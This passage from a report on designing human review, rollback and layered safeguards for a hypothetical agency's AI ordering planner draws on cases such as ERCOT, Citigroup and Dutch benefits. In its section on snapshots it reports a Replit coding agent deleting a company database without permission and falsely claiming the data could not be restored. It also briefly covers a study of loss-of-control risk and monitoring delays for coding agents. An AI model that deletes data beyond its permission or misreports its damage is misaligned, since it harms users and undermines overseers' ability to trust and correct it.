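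Later experiments mostly support his view of reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2,784 people checked ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures and scored participants on seven of them. Participants judged 66% to 68% of those seven correctly, while accepting every figure would have scored 43%.

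They spotted 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count. A reviewer at the agency would probably notice an extra zero but miss that the planner had used the wrong rate of use to calculate "ten days' stock".

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one suggested by the AI. They rejected fewer figures, and so missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person find errors and another correct them. Their participants were online workers. No group worked without the AI's suggestions, so the experiment does not show how much worse the suggestions made participants' performance.

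Review by professionals does not necessarily filter out an AI's bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the Commission's own account (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

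In an experiment covered by PsyPost, teachers marked work that deserved eight out of ten after seeing a suggested grade of five. They were less likely to correct the grade if it came from an AI than if it came from a colleague. But in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias towards automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

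Average accuracy can hide a reviewer's tendency to approve too readily. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 sound orders and 100 bad ones. One approves 70 sound orders and 10 bad ones, and the other approves 90 and 30. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second approves three times as many bad orders. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that showing people a recommendation made them readier to say yes, like the second reviewer. People who knew more about the task were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they needed no more evidence than others before agreeing.

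People can also start to ignore automated recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason people ignore automation.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a field trial in American child protection, where social workers have a few minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20 for some of the 4,681 cases in their trial. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families. The teams did not simply follow the score, and notes from their discussions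 suggest that having it left them more time to consider information the algorithm lacked, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but could not test this directly.

The trial tested whether a good algorithm helps people, so it does not refute Green, who asks whether people can catch a bad one. It does suggest that people are worth having when, like the social workers, they have information of their own and the score does not tell them what to do. Field research by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, likewise found that bank staff actively intervened in automated lending decisions at several stages. An approver at the agency who sees only the planner's figures has little to add.

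According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on bad advice if they decide before they see it, as the finance director does with the filters. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make the answer easy to check. A delivery note that shows the pack size would help more than a paragraph on why the planner chose the supplier.

The agency can also test its reviewers, as Green recommends. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six systems, judges whether review is nominal by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. A low rejection rate is a useful warning sign, but a reviewer who rejects a fifth of the orders may still be rejecting the wrong ones. The agency could mix 40 deliberately faulty orders, which the payment system would refuse even if approved, into each month's requests. If a reviewer approves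 90% of sound orders, approving 30% of the faulty ones would show that the review works, while approving 85% would show that it is a formality.

### How many cases a reviewer can handle

On a normal day, the checking model holds about 24 orders, made up of 5% of the 392 good ones (19.6) and 4.8 of the 8 bad ones. A buyer can release an obvious false alarm in three minutes, but comparing an order with the hospital's stock count and delivery notes takes about 15. At 15 minutes each, the 24 orders take about six hours, nearly one person's whole working day.

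Four out of five of these alarms are false, so approving everything is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer can easily slip into doing so. If an epidemic triples the number of orders, the reviewer faces 73 cases with five minutes for each.

It is unclear how much accuracy reviewers lose when they have less time. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, discusses an experiment in which people had 10 to 25 seconds for each case and the AI was often wrong. He writes that, at first glance, the results support the idea that people with more time follow bad advice less. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer with 15 minutes recognises 90% of the bad orders among those held, but only 75% with ten minutes and 50% with five.

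The agency could then raise the threshold, so that the checker holds an order only if it is three times the checker's own estimate instead of twice. Suppose this reduces false alarms from 5% to 2% of good orders, and the share of bad orders it holds from 60% to 50%. It could also release small held orders at once and have someone audit a random fifth of them afterwards. If half of the held orders are small, the tripled load looks like this:

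| Rule | Cases a day | Minutes per case | Bad orders stopped, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at twice the estimate | 73 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Hold at three times the estimate | 36 | 10 | 9.0 |
| The same, but audit a sample of small orders | 21 | 17 | 5.4 |

Raising the threshold stops more bad orders, even though the checker holds fewer orders, because the reviewer has time to look at them. Sampling stops fewer bad orders but can still save more money. If small orders make up a tenth of the money in the bad orders that the checker holds, sampling stops 81% of that money, compared with 75% without it. The agency should not use sampling for essential drugs, where a small order can matter a great deal. It could also keep the old threshold and add two reviewers, if it had trained them before the epidemic.

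Reviewers should see the largest risks first. According to the PRA, Citigroup's London firm had a monitoring system in May 2018 that did not rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with them one after another. An exchange rejected a pair of matching orders to buy and sell 3.5 million shares. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert about the sale until the market had closed. The firm bought two million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price, and lost 2.7 million dollars when the price fell back the next morning.

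### One approver, two, a panel or a waiting period

| Form | Staff time per case | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 15 minutes | A held order for gloves | One mistake, or one bribe, is enough |
| Two approvers | 30 minutes | The filters, or a supplier's new bank account | Each may rely on the other |
| Panel of five | 75 minutes | Tripling a hospital's supply of a scarce antibiotic | Slow, and a senior member may dominate |
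| Waiting period with a veto | Little, unless someone objects | Buying all of a drug from one manufacturer | Silence may mean that nobody looked |

If two approvers each miss 20% of bad orders and judge independently, both would miss only 4%. But if the second signs whatever the first has signed, the rate stays at 20%. Each should therefore decide without knowing the other's answer, and preferably from different information. For the filters, the finance director can check the need while someone else checks the price, the seller and the bank account. But if either can refuse an order, the agency will also refuse more good ones. If each wrongly refuses 5% of good orders, the two together refuse almost 10%.

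Five people who are each right 80% of the time reach the right decision by majority vote 94% of the time, if their errors are independent. Discussion makes their errors less independent but lets them share what they know. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the teams had about five members, and one typically looked up a source while another took notes. The score reduced inequalities between groups of children more when teams were larger, though the trial did not assign team sizes at random. A panel takes too much staff time for routine orders, since having five people review every held order would take the agency more than 30 hours of staff time a day.

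Under a waiting period, the decision takes effect automatically unless someone objects. Suppose the agency announces that it will buy all of a drug from one manufacturer in ten working days unless a hospital objects. If each of the 200 hospitals has an independent 2% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one does is 98%. If each hospital's chance falls to 0.1% because it assumes the others will read the notice, that chance drops to 18%. The agency can reduce this risk by asking five randomly chosen hospitals for a written answer. If a hospital objects, the board should rule by a deadline, as it does when someone disputes how a decision is classified.

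A waiting period suits decisions that are slow to take effect and affect many people. It would be useless for the Citigroup trade, which needed a refusal within seconds.

### Approval after the act

Sometimes nobody with authority can answer in time. Suppose a fire destroys a hospital's storeroom at 2 a.m., and replacing the stock will cost 60,000 euros a day for four days. Each day's order exceeds the 50,000-euro cap, and the finance director is asleep.

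The mandate can list situations in which the planner may act before getting approval. The planner orders the first day's supplies, schedules the rest and alerts the manager on call. If nobody with authority confirms by noon, the remaining orders, worth 180,000 euros, lapse. The hospital can still order within the ordinary limits, so a missed message does not leave it without supplies. Splitting the order matters because the hospital cannot return supplies it has already used if approval is refused at noon.

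British law treats emergency powers similarly. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations without Parliament's prior approval, but the regulations lapse within seven days of being laid before Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

An emergency measure with no expiry date can outlast the emergency by years. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a share when its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the pandemic, staff raised the threshold to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the accident in May 2022. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

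People find it hard to refuse something that has already happened, so the person who confirms should not be the one who invoked the emergency. That person should judge separately whether the planner was right to act at 2:00, given the information it had then, and whether the remaining orders should go ahead. The agency should also count how often the planner uses the emergency rule. Use once a year suggests real emergencies. If the planner uses it every week, either the ordinary limits are too low or someone has found that the rule is an easier way to get orders through, and the board should investigate.

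## Undoing a decision that went wrong

Some bad decisions will get past every earlier safeguard. Suppose a fault makes the medical-supplies agency's planner order 1 million euros of unneeded supplies a day, and a buyer notices after four days. The agency then has to restore the planner's old software or rules to stop further bad orders, and reverse the 4 million euros of orders already placed. It also has to compensate for losses that neither step can undo, such as the cost to a hospital of postponing operations because its budget had been spent on gloves.

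Stopping a system, restoring an earlier version and compensating the people it harmed are separate tasks. Australia stopped Robodebt in 2019 but will still be paying compensation in 2027. Restoring an earlier version can do harm if that version contains the fault, as Knight Capital's did. The agency should therefore stop the planner first, let the simple fallback rule place orders, and restore an earlier version only after an engineer has confirmed that it works.

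### Restoring software and records

A snapshot is a copy of a system's data and settings at one moment. If the agency takes one every night, it can restore the planner's catalogue and reorder levels to how they were before the fault.

The agency should keep the order records, however, and add new entries that cancel the bad orders, as accountants do when they correct a ledger. Restoring the records from four days ago would erase 1,600 orders from the database, but the suppliers would still deliver them. The planner would have no record of these deliveries and would order everything again.

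AI agents have made snapshots more important because an agent with the right password can delete a database in seconds. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a July 2025 case in which a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted, without permission, a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs. The agent told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that nobody could restore the data, but Replit recovered it from stored checkpoints. To find out what they can recover, staff should check the stored copies rather than ask the system that caused the damage.

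That month, another user, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's Gemini command-line tool to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the tool moved the files anyway, and each one overwrote the one before. He had no snapshot to restore.

A snapshot helps only if the agent cannot delete it too, so it needs separate storage and a separate password. With one snapshot a night, the agency could still lose a full day's records, or 400 orders. Hourly snapshots would limit the loss to a few dozen orders.

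An undo file is more precise for single changes. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should leave critical tasks, such as deleting accounts, to a fixed script instead of an agent. The script can record who changed what and when, along with the original state or the exact operation needed to restore it. If the planner lowers a reorder level from 300 boxes to 200, the file contains the instruction to set it back to 300.

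### Holding periods and bank transfers

A transaction is easiest to reverse before settlement, when money or goods change hands. American share trades settle one business day after the trade, so an exchange that cancels a trade on the same day doesn't have to recover any money. The agency can create a similar period by holding unusually large orders for a day before sending them to the supplier, so that a buyer can cancel them free of charge.

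Bank transfers leave much less time to correct a mistake. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells snapshots of systems that AI agents work on, told IT Brew that transfers, like other actions outside a company's own systems, are harder to undo. A company controls its own database, but once another bank has credited the money to a customer, the sender's bank generally cannot take it back on its own. It has to ask for the money back, and by then the recipient may have withdrawn it or moved it through several accounts.

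Even a known and solvent recipient may refuse to return a mistaken payment. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about 8 million dollars in interest, but sent almost 900 million. Some lenders returned their share, while others kept about 500 million in total. A court ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, two years after the mistake.

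Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to a further 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The agency could more simply agree with its suppliers to pay 30 days after delivery, which would let it dispute most bad orders before any money leaves its account.

### Preparing an offsetting action for each step

Many decisions consist of several steps, and a failure partway through can leave some done and others not. *Sagas* (1987), by the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, proposed a remedy for databases, where a long transaction could lock data for hours while other users needed it. The paper divides each long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and gives each step a compensating transaction that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps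 in reverse order.

An order at the agency could work like this:

| Step | Prepared offsetting action |
|---|---|
| Set aside 5,000 euros in the hospital's budget | Release the money |
| Send the order to the supplier | Cancel the order |
| Book a delivery slot at the hospital | Give up the slot |
| Pay the supplier | Claim a refund |

If the hospital has no free delivery slot, the system cancels the order and then releases the money, so nobody has to work out afterwards which steps went through.

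Offsetting a step may not restore the earlier state, because other people may have acted in the meantime. For instance, the hospital may have turned down another purchase for lack of money while the 5,000 euros were set aside. An offsetting action can also fail. If the connection drops during a cancellation, the system has to resend the request, and the supplier must recognise the order number so that it does not refund the agency twice. A step that cannot be offset should come last, after all the others have succeeded.

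### Cancelling trades and correcting prices

Exchanges can undo some trading errors, but within narrow limits. American exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning trades at prices far from the market price, and a firm normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. On the day of Knight Capital's accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to bear its losses on the others.

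Limits on cancelling trades protect people who traded in good faith. Suppose a trader buys a share at 12 dollars during a crash and resells it at 29. If the exchange cancels only her purchase, she still owes someone a share and has to buy one at the normal price of 30. She loses a dollar because of someone else's mistake.

Power markets correct prices more often. *Market Price Correction* (Drake, 2025), a paper for the board of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes ERCOT's rules. Real-time prices become final at 16:00 on the second business day, and until then ERCOT can correct significant errors itself. Afterwards only the board can correct them, and only if ERCOT has warned the market within 30 days. The correction must also change at least one company's bill for the day by more than 2% and $20,000, or by more than 20% and $2,000.

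Four recent corrections show how much depends on noticing the error quickly.

| Day affected | Error | Days until the decision to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Software set the limit on a group of power lines at 9,999 megawatts instead of 431 | 87 |
| 14 October 2025 | A software bug kept a false spike in the demand forecast | 56 |
| 20 November 2025 | Software applied a transmission limit that should not have been active | At most 4 |
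| Five days in January 2026 | A software defect affected certain generators | 126 to 142 |

ERCOT (2025) corrected the November prices before they became final. It noticed the October error after nine days and the June error after 11, and by then both corrections needed board approval. It nearly lost the chance to correct the June error. Drake (2025), an earlier paper also titled *Market Price Correction*, dates the first warning to the market to 25 July, two days before the 30-day limit.

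The sums were modest. The October correction changed ERCOT's bills by about 813,000 dollars in total and the June one by about 124,000. For the January days, ERCOT (2026) put the largest effect on any company in a single day at about 74,000 dollars.

Contracts outside the market can complicate even a routine correction. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, published wrong electricity prices for 28 and 29 March 2025 and corrected those for the 28th. Nodal Exchange's *Final Settlement Price Calculation for March 2025 ERCOT Futures* (2025) explains that ERCOT's board would not consider the prices for the 29th until 24 June. By then the March futures, contracts whose payout depended on that month's prices, had already settled.

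### The Texas price dispute of 2021

The same problem had occurred four years earlier on a much larger scale. In February 2021 a winter storm knocked out almost half of Texas's power generation, and ERCOT cut off about 4 million customers to save the grid. Its pricing formula did not account for these blackouts, so the wholesale price fell at times to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour when power was at its scarcest. On 15 February the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the blackouts, and ERCOT manually set them at the legal maximum of $9,000.

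ERCOT ended the last blackout instructions at 23:55 on 17 February, but it kept the price at 9,000 dollars until 9:00 on 19 February. On 4 March Potomac Economics, which monitors the market for the regulator, said that ERCOT had held the price for 32 hours longer than the order allowed, at a cost to the market of 16 billion dollars. It asked the regulator to correct the prices.

Potomac Economics (2021) gave much lower figures in a second letter a week later. Watson (2021), reporting for S&P Global, described this as a cut in the estimate from 16 billion to 3.2 billion, but the two figures measure different things.

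| Dollars | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| 16 billion | The overpricing of all the energy in the real-time market during the extra hours |
| 3.2 billion | What buyers and sellers of that energy would owe each other after a correction, net of their own generation and earlier purchases |
| 1 billion | Net payments to generators for profits they missed on energy that nobody needed and they did not produce |
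| 0.9 billion | The effect of capping the price of reserves at 9,000 dollars, a separate recommendation |

The extra 32 hours therefore shifted a net 4.2 billion dollars between companies, and all the proposed corrections together came to 5.1 billion. The net figure is smaller than the gross one because many utilities own power stations or buy in advance. If a utility's customers use 1,000 megawatt-hours and its own plants supply 900, it buys only 100. A price cut from 9,000 to 1,000 dollars per megawatt-hour then lowers the value of the energy by 8 million dollars but saves the utility only 800,000.

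The regulator refused to change the prices on 5 March. Its chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, said that companies had made real-time decisions based on those prices, and that it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg". He also warned that nobody could tell who would be hurt by a change. Many companies had hedged with futures, and Watson reports that one large exchange was due to settle the relevant contracts at 16:00 that day.

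Suppose a city buys a megawatt-hour at 9,000 dollars and a futures contract pays it 8,950, so the power costs it 50. The generator on the other side sells at 9,000, pays out 8,950 and keeps 50. If ERCOT cuts the price to 1,000 after the futures have settled, the city ends up 7,950 dollars ahead and the generator 7,950 behind, although both had agreed on a price of 50.

On 11 March D'Andrea added that the charges were not an error and that he had no authority to reverse them. ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, called the extension "a judgment call", meant to keep enough plants running and enough factories shut down to avoid new blackouts. Carrie Bivens, who led the monitor's ERCOT office, replied that ERCOT had plenty of reserves for most of that time. She acknowledged large costs on both sides of a correction but still recommended it (Watson).

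D'Andrea's argument was strongest for the energy trades, because companies had hedged them, and weaker for the payments for energy that nobody produced. Potomac Economics noted that the side effects on futures came almost entirely from the energy trades, and that companies could hardly insure against the other charges. It recommended correcting at least those charges and the reserve prices. If the regulator also corrected the energy prices, Potomac Economics would accept compensating generators that had run at a loss.

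The Texas Senate then voted 27 to 3 for a bill to correct the prices, but it stalled in the House. The board would lose its power to change the prices after 30 days. According to S&P Global's *No $16 billion price correction for ERCOT unless Texas governor takes action* (2021), Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick asked Governor Greg Abbott to have ERCOT at least announce that the prices were under investigation, which would have kept a correction possible. Abbott had not done so by 19 March, the day before the 30-day limit began to expire, and the prices remained unchanged.

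Other remedies did go ahead. Mayer Brown's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout (and Texas Two-Step)* (2021) describes how the regulator ordered ERCOT to recover payments for reserves that companies had never delivered. The attorney general reached an agreement to release about 24,000 customers of the bankrupt retailer Griddy from $29.1 million in unpaid bills. The legislature let companies finance their storm losses with bonds, which spread the cost over many years. These remedies were closer to what D'Andrea wanted, since Utility Dive reports that he preferred helping the people who were hurt to redoing the prices.

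In June 2024 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled on a related case, *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024), which concerned the regulator's two orders during the storm and not the extra 32 hours. Luminant, a power company that claimed to have lost a billion dollars, wanted the orders struck down. The regulator argued that the courts could not help Luminant, because ERCOT only passes money between companies and any refund would have to come from other participants. The court disagreed and wrote that the payments could "potentially" be reversed, citing ERCOT's rules and a market-wide resettlement just before the storm.

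Luminant still lost, 7 to 0. The justices held that the orders were lawful and that it was the regulator's job to decide when competition should give way to reliability. The law firm Reed Smith reads the ruling to mean that the authorities could resettle the prices but do not have to. The ruling therefore weakens D'Andrea's claim that a correction was nearly impossible, but it doesn't settle whether correcting the prices would have been wise.

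### Compensation for Dutch parents

When a planner has harmed thousands of households, returning the money is only the first step. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors or unfounded suspicions of fraud. It selected applications for checks using a risk-scoring program that counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

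By then the government had promised 30,000 euros to every recognised victim, regardless of their losses. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by the end of 2024 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. The government had first set aside about half a billion euros, but by 2022 it expected to spend more than 5 billion, and later estimates were higher. Paying 30,000 euros to each of 40,000 parents would take 1.2 billion, so most of the spending was for other things, including further damages, debt relief, help for children and the work of assessing claims. In 2025 the government planned to continue the work into 2027.

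A flat payment is quick but gives some people too much and others too little. Individual assessment is fairer, but many parents in the Netherlands waited years for it. The state also had to pay off many of the parents' private debts, because creditors might otherwise have taken the compensation.

Some losses had no remedy. Statistics Netherlands found that more than a thousand children of affected parents had been taken into care, though it could not determine from its figures whether the benefits affair was the cause.

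The agency could copy the combination on a small scale by paying a fixed sum to any hospital that ran short and letting hospitals claim individually for larger losses. It should pay the fixed sum without waiting for a claim.

### How much the agency can recover

When the buyer notices the fault, a quarter of the 4 million euros of excess orders is still in the one-day hold. Suppliers take back another 45% for a 20% fee. The remaining 30% is lost because the suppliers refuse returns or the goods will expire before anyone can use them.

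| Orders | Value in euros | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled during the hold | 1.0 million | 0 |
| Returned at a 20% fee | 1.8 million | 0.36 million |
| Not recoverable | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Total | 4.0 million | 1.56 million, or 39% |

The agency loses an average of 52 cents on each euro that leaves the hold. If staff stop the planner but take another day to cancel the held orders, the last million euros leaves the hold too, and the loss rises to €2.08 million. With a two-day hold, the loss would fall to €1.04 million.

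Hospitals need more stock to cover the delay a hold causes. Holding every order for a day would require another 2 million euros of stock, which costs 200,000 euros a year at 10%. A day's hold saves 520,000 euros per fault, so it would pay for itself only if such faults happened more than once every 2.6 years. If the agency holds only orders above a hospital's usual quantity, and these make up a tenth of its normal spending, the cost falls to 20,000 euros a year. The hold then pays for itself even if the fault occurs only once in 25 years. This narrower hold would not catch a fault that raised every order slightly.

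### Preparing a rollback

The agency should decide in advance who may do what. Any buyer on duty should be able to stop the planner without asking. The fallback rule costs 80,000 euros a day more than the planner, while this fault costs 520,000 a day, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 15%. An engineer should confirm any return to an old version, and the finance director should approve large reversals. Someone outside the purchasing department should decide on compensation, because the department would otherwise be judging its own mistake. In Texas, for example, ERCOT's chief executive defended an extension he had ordered himself.

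Deadlines should start from the day of the bad decision, because suppliers' return periods and ERCOT's 30 days start then. Staff also need permission to give notice before they know the full extent of an error. In October 2025, one day after finding the fault, ERCOT told the market that prices were under investigation. It published its analysis more than three weeks later. The agency could warn suppliers on the first day that it may return goods, and send the exact list afterwards.

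A search can find the suspect orders in minutes if the record of each order includes the planner's version, the catalogue entry it used, the approver's name and the action that would undo the order. Without these records, a buyer could not check the last day's 400 orders before the hold expired. The planner should be able to add to the records but not change them.

The agency should rehearse the whole procedure twice a year. Staff can plant faulty orders in a copy of the system, restore a snapshot, and measure the time from the alarm to the last cancellation. They should include a few suppliers who have agreed to take part, since a cancellation that works in the copy may still go to an email address that nobody reads. At least one rehearsal should happen while the engineer who usually does the work is away.

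### Waiting before an irreversible step

A decision that nobody can undo may be worth postponing. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the development of a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that if more information will arrive, the expected benefits of an irreversible choice must exceed its expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to use that information, even for someone who does not mind risk.

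Suppose the agency could buy all of a drug from one cheaper manufacturer, saving 600,000 euros a year for five years, or 3 million in total. The other manufacturer would then close its production line for good. The cheaper one has a 70% chance of proving reliable. If it doesn't, shortages and emergency purchases would cost the agency 5 million overall.

- If the agency switches now, it can expect to gain 0.7 × 3 million − 0.3 × 5 million, or 0.6 million euros.
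- If it waits a year and watches how the cheaper manufacturer serves other customers, it gives up one year's saving. It then switches only if the manufacturer has proved reliable, and can expect to gain 0.7 × 2.4 million, or 1.68 million euros.

Waiting is therefore worth 1.08 million euros. This result depends on the agency learning something during the year, since otherwise it would only lose the savings. It also depends on the switch being irreversible. If the other manufacturer could restart its line, so that a failure cost only 1 million, switching now would bring 1.8 million and would be better than waiting.

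The calculation assumes that nothing else is lost in the meantime. If a hospital will run out of insulin tomorrow, the agency should place the order even if the supplier doesn't accept returns, because a shortage would do harm that is harder to undo than the purchase.

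## Testing whether the safeguards work together

Suppose 10% of the medical-supplies agency's changes to its planner are faulty, simulation misses 30% of the faults, and the pilot misses 5%. If the two fail independently, 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.15% of all changes are faulty and get past both. At 50 changes a year, a fault would reach all the hospitals about once every 13 years.

The agency measured the pilot's 5% miss rate on faults that its staff had planted. Real faults that get past the simulation may also be harder for the pilot to catch. For example, if the simulation holds suppliers' prices fixed and the pilot is too small to change them, a rule that fails only when prices rise will pass both. If the pilot misses 40% of the faults that the simulation missed, 1.2 faults per 100 changes get through, or about one every 20 months. That is eight times as many as with a 5% miss rate.

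Adding safeguards won't catch a fault hidden by an assumption they all share. If one change in 100 has such a fault, the agency will release at least one faulty change in 100, however many of these checks it adds.

### Finding what the safeguards share

To find common causes, the agency can list everything each safeguard relies on and look for items that appear more than once.

| Shared item | Safeguards that rely on it | What could go wrong |
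|---|---|---|
| Data: the product catalogue | Checking model, simulation | A wrong pack size looks right to both |
| Vendor: one cloud provider | Limit service, checking model, snapshots | One outage removes all three |
| Specification: "ten days' stock" at the normal rate of use | Checking model, simulation, low-stock alarm | In an epidemic that triples use, all three accept just over three days' supply |
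| People: the buyers on duty | Approval, monitoring of the pilot, cancellation of bad orders | A serious fault requires all three jobs at once |
| Incentive: a savings target | Choice of scenarios, pilot hospitals and limits | The people who want the change design every test of it |

The list needs regular updating because safeguards can lose their independence without anyone intending it. A year after the agency gives its checking model a separate source for pack sizes, the IT department might merge the two databases to save money.

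### Layers-of-protection analysis

The chemical industry uses layers-of-protection analysis to decide how much credit each safeguard deserves. The Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed the method in the 1990s. The analyst picks one bad outcome and estimates how often each cause would produce it without any safeguards, then multiplies each frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails, adds up the results and compares the total with a target. AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool* counts a safeguard only if it prevents the outcome, is independent of the cause and of the other safeguards, and can be audited.

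*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) applies the method to a petrol tank that could overflow. Staff fill the tank 50 times a year and open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 fills, which could cause an overflow every four years if nothing stopped it. A stuck gauge could also cause an overflow, and the high-level alarm would fail too because it takes its reading from the same gauge.

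Suppose the bad outcome at the agency is that suppliers ship more than 1 million euros' worth of unneeded goods. The frequencies and failure rates below are invented.

| Cause | Times a year | Order limits fail | Checking model fails | Buyer fails to notice | Outcomes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong catalogue entry | 2 | 10% | 100% | 20% | 0.040 |
| Faulty version of the planner | 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.002 |
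| Wrong stock figures from hospitals | 1 | 10% | 100% | 20% | 0.020 |
| Total | | | | | 0.062 |

The checking model reads the same catalogue and stock figures as the planner, so the agency assumes it catches none of the errors in them. The agency can therefore expect the outcome about once in 16 years. If it had assumed that the checking model catches 90% of errors from every cause, it would have expected the outcome once in 125 years.

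Chambers warns against analysing only the worst cause. If the agency's target is at most once in 20 years, or 0.05 a year, the rate from catalogue errors alone is within it, but the combined rate from all three causes is not. A separate source for pack sizes would let the checking model also catch 90% of the catalogue errors, reducing the total to 0.026 a year, or once in 38 years.

These figures are rough because the method gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate even when analysts follow its rules, according to *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*. The agency should not read much into the difference between 16 and 20 years, but the difference between 16 and 125 is large enough to act on. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* points out that giving a partly dependent safeguard no credit is pessimistic, just as treating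 it as fully independent is optimistic. For example, a checking model that also looks at past orders might notice some catalogue errors.

Analysts often break the rule on independence. After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, British fuel companies sent analyses of their own tanks to the safety regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 of them in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Many failed to show that the safeguards were independent, often because two safeguards appeared to share a gauge or a controller. Some counted the same low staffing levels several times as a reason to expect few casualties. Only one tested how its result changed when an assumption changed.

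The estimated chance that all of a site's safeguards would fail ranged from 0.1% to 19%, although 11 of the 15 sites relied on the same two kinds of alarm. The reviewers worked from the companies' paperwork and acknowledged that some of their criticisms might be wrong.

### Leveson's systems method

Layers-of-protection analysis covers only the causes that someone has listed, and it assumes that accidents happen because something fails. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on separately written programs with John Knight, developed a method for accidents that happen even though every part works as designed. It is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get, and then asks how each instruction could be unsafe. For the instruction to stop the agency's planner, there are four possibilities:

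- Nobody gives it, perhaps because each buyer on duty assumes that another has.
- Someone gives it when it does harm, for instance by mistaking the large orders at the start of an epidemic for a fault.
- Someone gives it too late, after the bad orders have left the one-day hold.
- Someone ends it too soon and restarts the planner before an engineer has repaired it.

The analyst then works out how each could happen, which often reveals conflicts between safeguards. Suppose a buyer stops the planner and the simple fallback rule takes over. The rule orders from the nearest approved supplier, so one supplier's weekly orders rise from 1 million euros to 1.6 million. The agency's 25% limit on weekly growth blocks everything above 1.25 million, and some hospitals run short even though the buyer, the fallback rule and the limit all did what they were supposed to.

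Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. They found that a sound control can become useless if it acts too late, and they questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough given how fast agents work. At the rate Knight Capital lost money, a 30-minute delay would have cost about $300 million.

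Carlucci and colleagues also found that published safety frameworks named someone who could widen an agent's use but nobody who could narrow it. The agency could easily make the same mistake. If managers raise limits whenever an order gets stuck and nobody has the job of lowering them, the limits will rise every year, and each increase will look reasonable by itself. The study used public documents, so a company may have given someone this job without publishing it. Carlucci and colleagues also say that other analysts would plausibly get different results.

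Because STPA gives no probabilities, the agency could use it first to find causes and conflicts, then use layers-of-protection analysis to decide which matter most.

### Compound's faulty upgrade

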